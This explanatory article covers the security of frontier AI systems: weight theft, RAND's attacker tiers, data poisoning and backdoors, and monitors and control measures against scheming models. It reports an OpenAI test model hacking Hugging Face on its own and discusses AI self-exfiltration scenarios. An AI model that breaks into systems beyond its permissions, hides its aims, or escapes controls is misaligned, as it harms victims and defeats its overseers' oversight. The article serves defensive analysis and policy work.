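# Cybersecurity of advanced AI systems: why AI safety depends on it

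## The parts of an AI system and who might attack it

Cybersecurity for advanced AI systems means protecting AI models, and the data, computers and organizations behind them, from theft, tampering and disruption. Much of it is ordinary computer security, such as strong passwords, prompt software updates and guarded buildings.

The core of a modern AI system is a file of numbers called weights. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns text into more text through billions of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training program starts with random weights and adjusts them over weeks or months until the model predicts its training text well. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model or alter it.

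Developers test a model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards before they release it. Safety depends on security because those tests and safeguards are reliable only while the model stays unaltered and under the developer's control.

### From training data to public service

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones, a scheme that NIST first drew up for supercomputers. The computing zone has the processors that train and run models. The data storage zone keeps datasets and saved models, the access zone connects the centre to outside networks, and the management zone has the tools administrators use to configure and monitor everything else. The draft leaves out the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain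 and the staff, though an attacker can come in through any of them.

Developers scrape much of a model's training data from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators. RAND, a US research organization, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that they therefore have less exclusive control over the data than over the weights. The data comes in through a transfer node, a machine in the access zone that moves large volumes between outside storage and the centre's own. It usually ends up in object storage, a system for very large collections that supports only two basic operations, "put" and "get". Programs in the computing zone then split the text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word. The people who shape this data include the engineers who filter it, the vendors who sell it and many web authors who have never dealt with the developer.

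Training happens in the computing zone on accelerators, which are chips suited to the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's Tensor Processing Units. A large cluster links tens of thousands of them. Each accelerator keeps weights and training data in fast memory packaged with the chip and exchanges updates with the others over dedicated networks. The cluster also runs many layers of software, including the chip vendor's drivers, open-source libraries such as PyTorch, and schedulers such as Kubernetes that assign work to machines. Much of this code comes from outside the company. Researchers write the training code, while administrators run the cluster from the management zone. Administrators can restart or reconfigure a server through its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor that works independently of the server's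 operating system.

At this scale hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks. The training program therefore frequently saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, to the storage zone. The developer ends up with many copies made during training, and a late one may be nearly as capable as the finished model. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around a company's main defences.

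Before a company releases the last checkpoint to customers, researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on narrower material. Testers probe it for dangerous abilities, often inside a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to other systems. Employees may also use it in their own work, including as an agent that writes and runs code. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) notes that models in development may not yet have completed safety and alignment training. A research cluster can therefore hold a model with fewer restraints than any available to the public.

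To run the public service, the developer copies the weights to inference servers, machines in the computing zone that load the weights into accelerator memory and answer requests. A customer's request first reaches a gateway, usually in the access zone. The gateway tracks and limits usage, applies some content filters and routes the request to a server, which generates the reply token by token. Operators often log both the request and the reply. Programs usually reach the service through an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of commands that lets them get answers but not the weights.

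The developer may own none of these machines. Cloud companies rent out data centres to many tenants, who may share a single accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in these shared data centres: users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights protected, and the operator worries about malicious code from tenants. Sometimes a separate organization runs the model on its own premises. RAND treats this setting as one of five environments that need protection, along with training, research, internal deployment and the public API.

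### How a model differs from other software

The most valuable part of the system is the model's weights, which are stored in a single compact file. RAND gives two reasons for concentrating on them. First, they combine the results of everything expensive that goes into a model, including computing power that reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Second, they are easier to guard than the other inputs. A frontier model's weights fit on a few disks, but they still take up terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or prevent.

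In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to the RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that the techniques behind AI progress, unlike model weights, are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads. Some are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A thief who learns a technique still needs data, engineers and computing power to use it, whereas a thief with the weight file has a working model at once. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain techniques more valuable than weights in some respects, because a technique can improve every later model.

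The weights also have to be in usable form whenever the model runs. Encryption protects them on a disk or in transit, but an accelerator needs the unencrypted numbers to compute every token of every reply. A company that sells access around the clock therefore keeps working copies of its most valuable asset on machines that answer strangers' requests. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data even from the machine's administrators, can reduce this exposure. Software can also reduce it by restricting access to the weights, since most users of a model, including most employees, don't need to read them.

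It is also impossible to check a model for tampering by reading it. An auditor who suspects a hidden function in ordinary software can go through the source code, though this is slow, but a model's billions of weights can't be read that way. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that the file has changed since yesterday, but not whether yesterday's version was clean. If someone tampered with the training data, the hashes will all match even though the model was compromised from the start. Guo and Tomlinson describe a related problem with regulated data, which is that an operator can hardly prove that a model has not memorized something private, because models are black boxes.

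### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security professionals group their aims under these three words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) applies them to the company's critical assets, including model weights.

Confidentiality means that only authorized people can get at secret information. A contractor who copies the weights to a private drive breaches it, even though the model still works as before. Integrity means that nobody alters anything without authority. Someone violates it, without stealing anything, by slipping doctored documents into the training set so that the model gives bad answers on one subject. Availability means that the system keeps working. Guo and Tomlinson describe attackers who undermine it with inputs that require so much computation that the service slows down or stops.

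The aims can conflict. Frequent checkpoints help availability because a training run can resume after a failure, but each checkpoint is another copy of the model to keep confidential.

### Where the safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent harmful use or behaviour. Developers train some safeguards into the model's weights, for example by teaching the model to refuse certain requests, filtering hazardous material out of its training data, or trying to remove particular knowledge after training (called unlearning). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classes filtering and unlearning as "capability limitation" because they change the training process or the weights. Safeguards trained into the weights have no fixed place on NIST's map, because they are part of the weights file and go wherever it is copied or moved.

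Other safeguards are separate programs around the model. Classifiers, typically smaller models that label text as harmful or harmless, screen requests and replies at the gateway or near the inference server. Account controls restrict who may use the service and how much. Monitors look for misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes one such monitoring system, for use inside the company. It starts with activation probes, small detectors that read the model's internal state as it computes. A second model then acts as reviewer, followed by an investigative agent and further automated investigation, and human staff respond. By November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

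All these programs run on machines that the operator controls. A person with a copy of the weights can run the model elsewhere without these programs. The NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, observed that when developers publish a model's weights, running the model locally keeps a user's data private but also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

Organizations add their own safeguards through tests and release decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured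 safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

The safeguards change as a model moves towards release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) pairs research with sandboxes, internal use with alignment tests and close monitoring, and public use with protection against misuse at scale. A release decision is based on tests of one particular checkpoint, so it means little if the servers then load a different one. This can happen by accident. Guo and Tomlinson warn that staff might deploy an incorrect or unapproved model, and recommend that a person give final approval before any model goes into production.

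### Attackers and security levels

Defending against a teenager with a downloaded hacking tool requires different measures from defending against a foreign intelligence service. RAND sorted attacks into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. Each tier has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, with a list of suggested controls.

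| Tier | Typical attackers | Staff and time | Budget for the operation | Matching level of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops them |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most |
| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | SL3: likely stops them |
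| OC4 | State-sponsored groups, foreign intelligence agencies | 100 people with varied skills, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4: likely stops most |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, years ahead of public expertise, over several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly be said to stop most |

The tiers are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has a badge and a login. RAND put insiders and syndicates in the same tier because robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap. That tier is above SL2, so a company at SL2 has not planned for insiders at all, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for such a company.

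The budgets understate states' resources because each covers a single operation and leaves out the infrastructure and hacking tools that an intelligence service has already built and can reuse. States also run many operations. RAND cites a newspaper report that US spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out more than 100 a year at the OC4 tier.

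That frequency matters because of the word "likely" in the definitions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company safety policies, criticises RAND for attaching no probability to the word. It also quotes one company's even vaguer promise of security "generally aligned with RAND SL 2". A defence that stops 95 percent of OC4 operations and one that stops 99 percent both fit the word "likely". But if a developer faces ten independent operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) with the first defence and about 10 percent with the second.

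The scale also measures only protection against the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND's report set aside integrity and availability, so a high security level is not direct evidence that the training data is free of poisoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues now call the original grades "weight security levels" to distinguish them from a parallel set for know-how, and their work also deals mainly with confidentiality.

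Even so, the scale has become the field's common reference. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reviews RAND's tiers among existing ways to profile adversaries, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the top level, SL5, into draft requirements, aiming to keep it achievable by 2028 or 2029. A private company may not be able to reach that level alone. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) concluded from interviews and a workshop with leaders from industry, government and civil society that AI labs face nation-state threats that no single company can address.

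Two kinds of attacker, the developer's own government and the AI itself, fit the table badly. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, but acknowledges that a company will have a significantly harder time in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. Guo and Tomlinson count autonomous agents as insiders, and Gekker and colleagues want developers to model an advanced system attacking the infrastructure that hosts it. An agent with permission to read a company's code and start jobs on its cluster already has much of the access that puts a human employee in OC3.

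## Why safety measures depend on security

Many industries treat safety and security as separate jobs. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) gives aviation, nuclear energy, chemistry and power grids as examples. In *Why Security Comes First*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage says roughly that safety is the absence of accidents and security means that nobody can steal the technology or tamper with it. An AI company can have a team for each, but if the security team fails, what the safety team has told the public may no longer be true.

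### From a safety claim to an attacker

Suppose a developer says that its new model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Testers asked one checkpoint for such help and recorded its answers, and classifiers blocked most of the harmful ones. The company also has staff who close suspicious accounts and fix flaws found in the safeguards. All of this is evidence about that checkpoint's weights when they are used with those safeguards and run by that company.

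Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the safeguards the developer built around it. The thief can also remove the trained refusals with a little further training. The developer can't repair the stolen copy or see what people ask it. The theft may also happen before the developer has finished the safeguards. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of how the US government might respond to AI threats, describes a scenario in which a state steals a very powerful model from an American company and deploys it too early, causing widespread loss of control.

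Tampering changes the model, or what the operator knows about it, while leaving the operator in place. An attacker can plant material in the training data that gives the model a hidden behaviour the tests don't trigger, or get into the evaluation system and alter the recorded scores without changing the model. Either attack leads the developer to make a false safety claim in good faith.

An intruder with an administrator's password may be able to bypass a model's safeguards without copying or altering the model. The intruder could exempt one account from the classifiers or route its requests around the gateway, while every other customer still gets the safeguarded service.

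The developer's claim that the model is safe therefore holds only as long as nobody who can defeat the company's security attacks it. A company at SL3 on RAND's scale can make that claim if the only attackers are amateurs and criminal gangs, but not if a foreign intelligence agency wants the model.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) treats security as a condition of some safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. These safety cases rely on control measures, such as restrictions and monitoring, that should prevent harm even if the model is scheming, meaning that it hides its real aims from its developers. They assume that the developer uses these measures at all times, and the paper names theft as a major reason the assumption could fail. Someone who has stolen the weights, or the key insights for reproducing the system, can run it without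 the controls. The paper therefore calls for security proportionate to the interest of likely attackers, who range from human and AI insiders to states.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the condition can matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Let *a* be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe while it stays secure, *b* the chance of a breach, and *c* the chance of a catastrophe after a breach. Then:

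risk = (1 − *b*)*a* + *bc*

If *a* = 0.1%, *b* = 10% and *c* = 5%, the cases without a breach contribute 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.09%, and the cases with one contribute 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%. Breaches account for most of the 0.59% total, even though they happen only one time in ten.

A developer that can afford only one project could reduce the total risk to 0.545% by improving safety training enough to halve *a*, or to 0.345% by improving security enough to halve *b*. Even perfect safety training, with *a* at zero, would leave a risk of 0.5%. In general, halving *b* helps more than halving *a* whenever *bc* is greater than *a*.

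The result depends heavily on *c*. If a breach raised the chance of catastrophe only to 0.2%, the total would be 0.11%. Halving *a* would then cut it to 0.065%, while halving *b* would cut it only to 0.105%. Nobody has measured *c*, and it depends on who gets in. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a blog post by multipliercg for people who might work on the problem, describes four scenarios: a terrorist uses an unguarded model to make a bioweapon, a company or state loses control of a self-improving system, a government makes its tyranny permanent, and an AI copies itself out and spreads.

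The formula uses a single *b* for theft, tampering and takeover, though these differ in likelihood and harm. It treats all catastrophes as equally bad. It also covers only one developer, so it leaves out any harm that a rival's model would have done anyway.

The three numbers are also not independent. Tighter network security lowers *b*, and may lower *a* too because the model itself has fewer ways out. But excluding independent testers for security reasons may raise *a*. Ladish argues in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that an actor willing to steal a model is probably under pressure and unlikely to be careful with it, which raises *c*. And if an attacker has altered the tests, the developer's estimate of *a* is wrong.

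### How the argument developed

Jeffrey Ladish and Heim made an early version of this argument in May 2022, in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and expected states and other rivals to hack its developers and their suppliers. They argued that good security would make it harder for incautious groups to get such a system and would reduce the competitive pressure developers feel. They also warned that security is hard to add later. Ladish worked on security at Anthropic, and later said that its whole security team at the time was two people working part time.

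A reader of Ladish and Heim objected that very little AI research spreads between researchers through espionage, but agreed that misaligned AIs should not leak. The objection applies less to the theft of a finished model than to ideas, which mostly spread in other ways.

In 2024 RAND focused on finished models, because a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough computing power to abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring. RAND took no position on which models deserve protection, saying this depends on what a model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get the same abilities elsewhere.

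In January 2025, Brundage went further and argued that security should come before safety. Brundage wrote that you can't govern a technology that won't stay in one place, or ensure good safety practices if you don't know who has the model. The essay also describes an incentive problem, since a company pays for its own security while the harm from a theft falls largely on other people, and the company may never learn of the theft.

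Brundage also argues that AI may greatly speed up safety research, because one model can help researchers make the next one safer, while secure chips, data centres and staff clearances take longer to arrange than the time between model generations. This is a good reason to start early on security, but it doesn't show that security matters more than safety research. Brundage accepts that in practice developers should work on both at once.

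In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), a co-leader of a cross-industry group working towards SL5, put more weight on sabotage of training data and models. By February 2026 the argument had also appeared in the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations. Its box on weight security compares a stolen model with an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights. The stolen model would pose similar risks, but potentially without any of the mitigations, and the thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that push companies to be careful.

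According to the same box, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. The case for weight security therefore rests on reasoning about what a thief could do, and on thefts of other things. The lack of confirmed cases isn't very reassuring, though. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected such a theft had already happened, because victims never detect most attacks by states. Bengio and colleagues say some security improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

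### Open-weight models are only months behind

A thief gains little by stealing the best model if anyone can download one nearly as good. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the AI research group Epoch AI, put the average lag of downloadable models behind the best ones at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the lag had averaged four months since January, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on the group's index of general capability. The lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October 2026.

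Open-weight models can already do real damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. Competitors can also copy a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).

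This objection is partly right. In the worked example, *c* should count only the harm a breach adds beyond what people can already do with models they download. If a company's model is no better than a free one, *c* is not much bigger than *a*, and guarding the weights achieves little. RAND accepts this, saying that securing copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

Open models may be further behind the strongest closed models than they appear. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Such comparisons also use models that outsiders can test, but a thief could steal one that the developer hasn't released yet.

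Even a few months can be valuable, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without the safeguards. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first analysis of this gap in cyber capabilities and described the gap as preparation time. The theft of a new model would take that time away. The loss would have been large in April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen.

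Bengio and colleagues warn against judging each open release only by the risk it adds. Each release can look acceptable because the previous model was almost as capable, while the total risk keeps growing. The same problem arises if developers excuse weak security on the grounds that a stolen model would be only slightly better than an openly available one.

Thiergart gives a reason for security that doesn't depend on the gap. If the United States and China were level, and AI systems did much of the research that produces better AI, progress could become so fast that a country which lost a few weeks or months to sabotage might never catch up. Each side would then have a strong motive to sabotage the other. Thiergart admits that nobody knows how long a setback would have to last to be decisive, so this is speculation. But the objection fails against tampering in general, because a free, clean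 model of the same quality does not help a hospital whose own model has been altered to give bad advice.

### A determined state will get in anyway

Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (early 2025) gives the arguments for giving up on security before answering them. Defenders have to guard every way in because an attacker needs only one. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost about a billion dollars and worked despite serious Iranian precautions. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. RAND concluded in 2024 that it was not then feasible to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. Strict security also slows research, so a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors.

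Brundage proposes that companies give up on protecting most of their algorithmic ideas and concentrate on the weights of the few most capable models, which are easier to guard. Governments and companies could share the cost of the research and publish secure designs for others to copy.

Brundage also points out that security sometimes works. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York. The organizations that vouch for the identity of websites protect secret keys that billions of people rely on every day and that would be worth billions to a thief. The keys are an encouraging but loose comparison for model weights, because the most valuable keys can stay in a vault and be taken out for a few operations a year, while a popular model's weights are in use all day on thousands of machines.

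But the defence doesn't have to be perfect. Brundage's standard is that stealing a model should cost much more than building an equivalent one, so that even a rich state would have little reason to steal. In the worked example, halving the chance of a breach removed about two fifths of the total risk. States also respond to threats. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as their top priority, though it's unclear how well deterrence would work on a government that believed its future depended on AI.

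If the most capable states will always be able to break into AI developers' systems, as pessimists believe, safety still depends on security. Safety claims about the most dangerous models become weaker, however, because nobody can justify them for a world that includes those states. A commenter on Ladish and Heim's essay called it an untested hypothesis that anyone can secure AGI development, and added that many alignment strategies would be ruled out if nobody can.

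### Secrecy hinders scrutiny and concentrates power

Open weights let outside researchers find flaws that the developer missed, and let people with little money adapt a model, for example to a minority language. Bengio and colleagues count both among the benefits of open weights. Both groups lose this access when a developer keeps the weights private.

Some defenders prefer open models too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI model broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The risk researcher Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

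But outsiders can examine a model without getting a copy of it, because a company can let auditors run their tests, or even study the weights, on its own machines. Gekker and colleagues list audit methods and sharing incident reports among their top ten priorities. Three of the researchers disclose that they work for Irregular, which sells such audits. Audits are still only a partial substitute for openness, since the developer usually decides whom to invite and what they may see.

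The burden of secrecy also depends on what a company is trying to hide. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting research ideas relies on compartmentalization, or dividing up information so that few people know the whole. At higher security levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and communication. The team expects protecting research ideas to conflict with productivity more sharply than protecting model weights would. Brundage's narrower programme would preserve most of the openness among researchers.

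Audits do much less about the concentration of power. Ladish believes that companies can't reach SL5 without heavy government involvement, but he is also quite worried about a government having exclusive control of one of the most powerful technologies ever. He calls for ways to keep that government accountable but admits he has no clear plan. Security keeps the weights with their current operator, so if that operator is the danger, whether a government or a company's own leadership, better security makes things worse. In the worked example, this harm is part of *a*, which could rise as *b* falls. No engineering measure in the security literature removes this problem, which requires laws and oversight of whoever holds the model.

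### A secure model may still be misaligned

Securing a data centre doesn't change the aims that a model picked up in training. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, could cause a catastrophe without a hacker's help. If we raise *a* to 2% in the worked example and keep the other numbers the same, the total risk is 2.3%. Halving *b* would lower it only to 2.15%, while halving *a* would lower it to 1.4%. Someone who thinks misalignment is that likely should put alignment first.

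Security still has some effect on *a*, because defenses against thieves can also contain a model. In July 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face on its own, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). Thiergart doesn't believe anyone could indefinitely contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), but strong containment would give researchers more time to find a better solution.

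Security would still be necessary even if alignment succeeded. Someone who steals the weights of a well-aligned model can retrain it for other purposes. Many plans for alignment also assume a careful developer. Ladish gives the example of OpenAI's former plan to use roughly human-level AI systems for alignment research. Those systems could also work on making AI more powerful, and a thief in a hurry might use them only for that.

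### Which claims need security most

Safety claims depend on security to different degrees. The table sorts common claims by what an attacker could do to them.

| Safety claim | How tampering or takeover could make it false | What happens after theft |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Someone alters the test results or swaps the weights | It stays largely true until the thief trains the ability in |
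| The model has no harmful aims of its own | Someone poisons the training data | It stays true until the thief retrains the model |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | Someone plants a backdoor | It fails once the thief trains the refusals away |
| Classifiers and monitors catch misuse | An intruder switches them off | It fails at once, because they stay behind |
| The developer will withdraw the model if it proves dangerous | An intruder keeps a hidden copy running | It fails at once, because the thief has a copy |

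Claims that a model lacks dangerous abilities depend least on confidentiality. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which removing harmful material from the training data was ten times more effective against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, though such filtering may also remove some useful abilities. A developer that relies on filtering therefore risks less if its model is stolen than one that relies on classifiers. But all five claims depend on integrity, because each is based on tests or training that an attacker could corrupt. Securing the weights is therefore not enough on its own, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* also concludes.

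A claim that a model is safe needs more security behind it as the model becomes more capable, because more dangerous models attract stronger attackers and let them do more harm. If a model offers nothing beyond what people can already download, its developer may guard the weights lightly and still be right that the model is safe, but it needs stricter control over who can edit the training data.

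## Theft of model weights

Most ways to steal a model's weights are not specific to AI. RAND lists 38 techniques, called attack vectors, in nine categories. A vector made the list if someone had demonstrably used it against a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported uses that have never become public. The examples below therefore come mainly from banks, shops and government agencies.

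| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Uses a software flaw to run programs on the company's machines | Attackers used four unknown flaws to spy on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Logs in as a legitimate user | Hackers got into Dropbox with a password that an employee had also used on LinkedIn |
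| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks the system that decides who gets in | Intruders at DigiNotar, which vouched for websites' identity, issued false certificates that exposed Iranians' Google accounts |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a copy or an entrance that nobody guards | A thief took a laptop with records on 17.5 million US veterans and service members |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploits AI software or the model's own answers | A flaw revealed in 2024 let one program read what another had left in a GPU's memory |
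| Hard-to-reach data and networks | 3 | Listens in, or reaches machines with no internet connection | The CIA picked up signals from an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in the office below the embassy |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets to the machines in person | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a London bank |
| Supply chain | 3 | Comes in through a supplier | Hackers entered the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor |
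| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, threatens or plants people | The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow, by his own account for money |

Stealing model weights usually takes several attack vectors in sequence. An attacker might log in with a contractor's password, exploit a software flaw to gain administrator rights, and find a forgotten checkpoint on a research server. The attacker must still transfer terabytes of data out of the network.

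Some attack vectors help with only one step of a theft. For example, an attacker could use a side channel, such as a chip's power consumption or sound, to get an encryption key, then decrypt a copy of the weights taken by other means. The key is tiny, whereas many people think a whole set of weights is too big to leak this way. Isolation from the internet can also fail. One expert told RAND that classified networks meant to be isolated accidentally connect to the internet about 300 times a year.

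Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, argues in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that organizations have never heard of about 98 percent of the components in their own systems. Many of these could undermine their security.

A foreign government can recruit an employee more easily if its recruiter lies about who they work for. The recruiter might pose as a transparency campaigner to an employee who thinks the company should be more open, or as an ally in slowing AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast. The employee may never learn that a foreign government was involved.

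### Which attackers can use which vectors

RAND asked its experts how likely an attacker from each tier would be to succeed with each attack vector. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), in steps of 20 points. The researchers showed the experts draft scores, collected their objections and held workshops where they could debate them. The published scores are rough averages. If an expert called an attack infeasible for a tier but documented cases showed otherwise, the researchers relied on the cases.

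An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain. Each score assumes that the target is an average technology company with SL1 defences and that the attacker is the most capable in its tier. The scores also reflect the attacker's willingness to bear the cost and risk, which helps explain why even the strongest states get only a 2 for a military takeover of the data centre.

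The table below counts how many of the 38 vectors each tier could use, according to these scores.

| Tier | Vectors with more than a 20% chance of success | Vectors with more than a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 (amateurs) | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 (lone professionals) | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 (criminal groups, insiders) | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 (state-sponsored groups) | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 (top priorities of the strongest states) | 38 | 29 |

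The number of usable attack vectors nearly doubles between OC2 and OC3. The score for bribery and extortion rises from 1 to 4, and the score for finding and using a zero-day (a software flaw its maker doesn't know about) rises from 2 to 4. RAND found zero-days on sale for $10,000 to $2.5 million, so a lone hacker's whole budget would buy at most one of the cheapest.

States have many more zero-days. A company with layered defences may withstand an intruder who has two, but an intruder with 50 can defeat layer after layer, including the monitoring software. Chinese law requires people who discover zero-days to tell the state before they tell the software's maker, which gives Chinese agencies a steady supply.

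RAND gives nine attack vectors the lowest score for OC3 and a higher score only for states (RAND puts the number at eight in its text, but its table shows nine). One of these vectors is training agents for years to get hired into sensitive jobs.

### How far to trust the estimates

RAND's scores are not the odds of a theft, because they leave out the chaining of attack vectors. Suppose a route to the weights has three independent steps and the attacker has a 70 percent chance at each. The whole route then works 34 percent of the time (0.7³). If the attacker can try two such routes, the chance that at least one works is 57 percent. The experts also had an average company in mind, and a leading AI company should be harder to steal from.

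The experts agreed more about weak attackers than about states, and more about ordinary hacking than about attacks through spies, break-ins or suppliers. Most commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. They rated model extraction, working out a model's weights from its answers, anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible.

The scores for states may be too low. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based on public cases would miss most of them.

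The estimates also date from 2024, and RAND marked seven vectors as liable to change very rapidly: tricking staff, cracking passwords and all five AI-specific attacks. One of those five is distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers of the target model. RAND gave it at most a 40 percent chance of success for any attacker below OC5, but in September 2026 US agencies said that six Chinese companies had used it on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

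The scores for amateurs may be out of date too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected new ratings from 20 experts for a 2026 study of research ideas. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and compromised open-source software. In 2024, amateurs had received the lowest score for attacks through outside code. But the two sets of ratings are only loosely comparable, because the new ones concern ideas rather than weights and the team converted them from yes-or-no answers.

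The ranking of the tiers is therefore more reliable than any single number, and the numbers for amateurs and criminals are more reliable than those for states.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

A stolen weights file gives the thief a working model immediately and can also reveal some of the techniques used to build it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

To run the model, the thief still needs computing power and the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts fit together. RAND considers the architecture easier to steal than the weights because it is small and many employees know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights.

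Running a model costs far less than training one. RAND estimated in 2024 that it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5 for about 750,000 words. The hardware is more of an obstacle for a small group. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so a thief would need at least six accelerators with 192 gigabytes of memory each, working together, plus room for the text being processed. A criminal gang could rent that many. Serving the model to millions of people would take thousands of accelerators, which would be hard to get without the backing of a state or a large company.

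The thief also needs software that can run the model. Free programs can run the well-known open-weight models, but a closed model may rely on custom code that the thief would have to reconstruct. A rival AI company or a major state has engineers who could do this, but a terrorist group probably doesn't. The stolen weights also don't include the search tools, instructions and other software that help a commercial product perform at its best.

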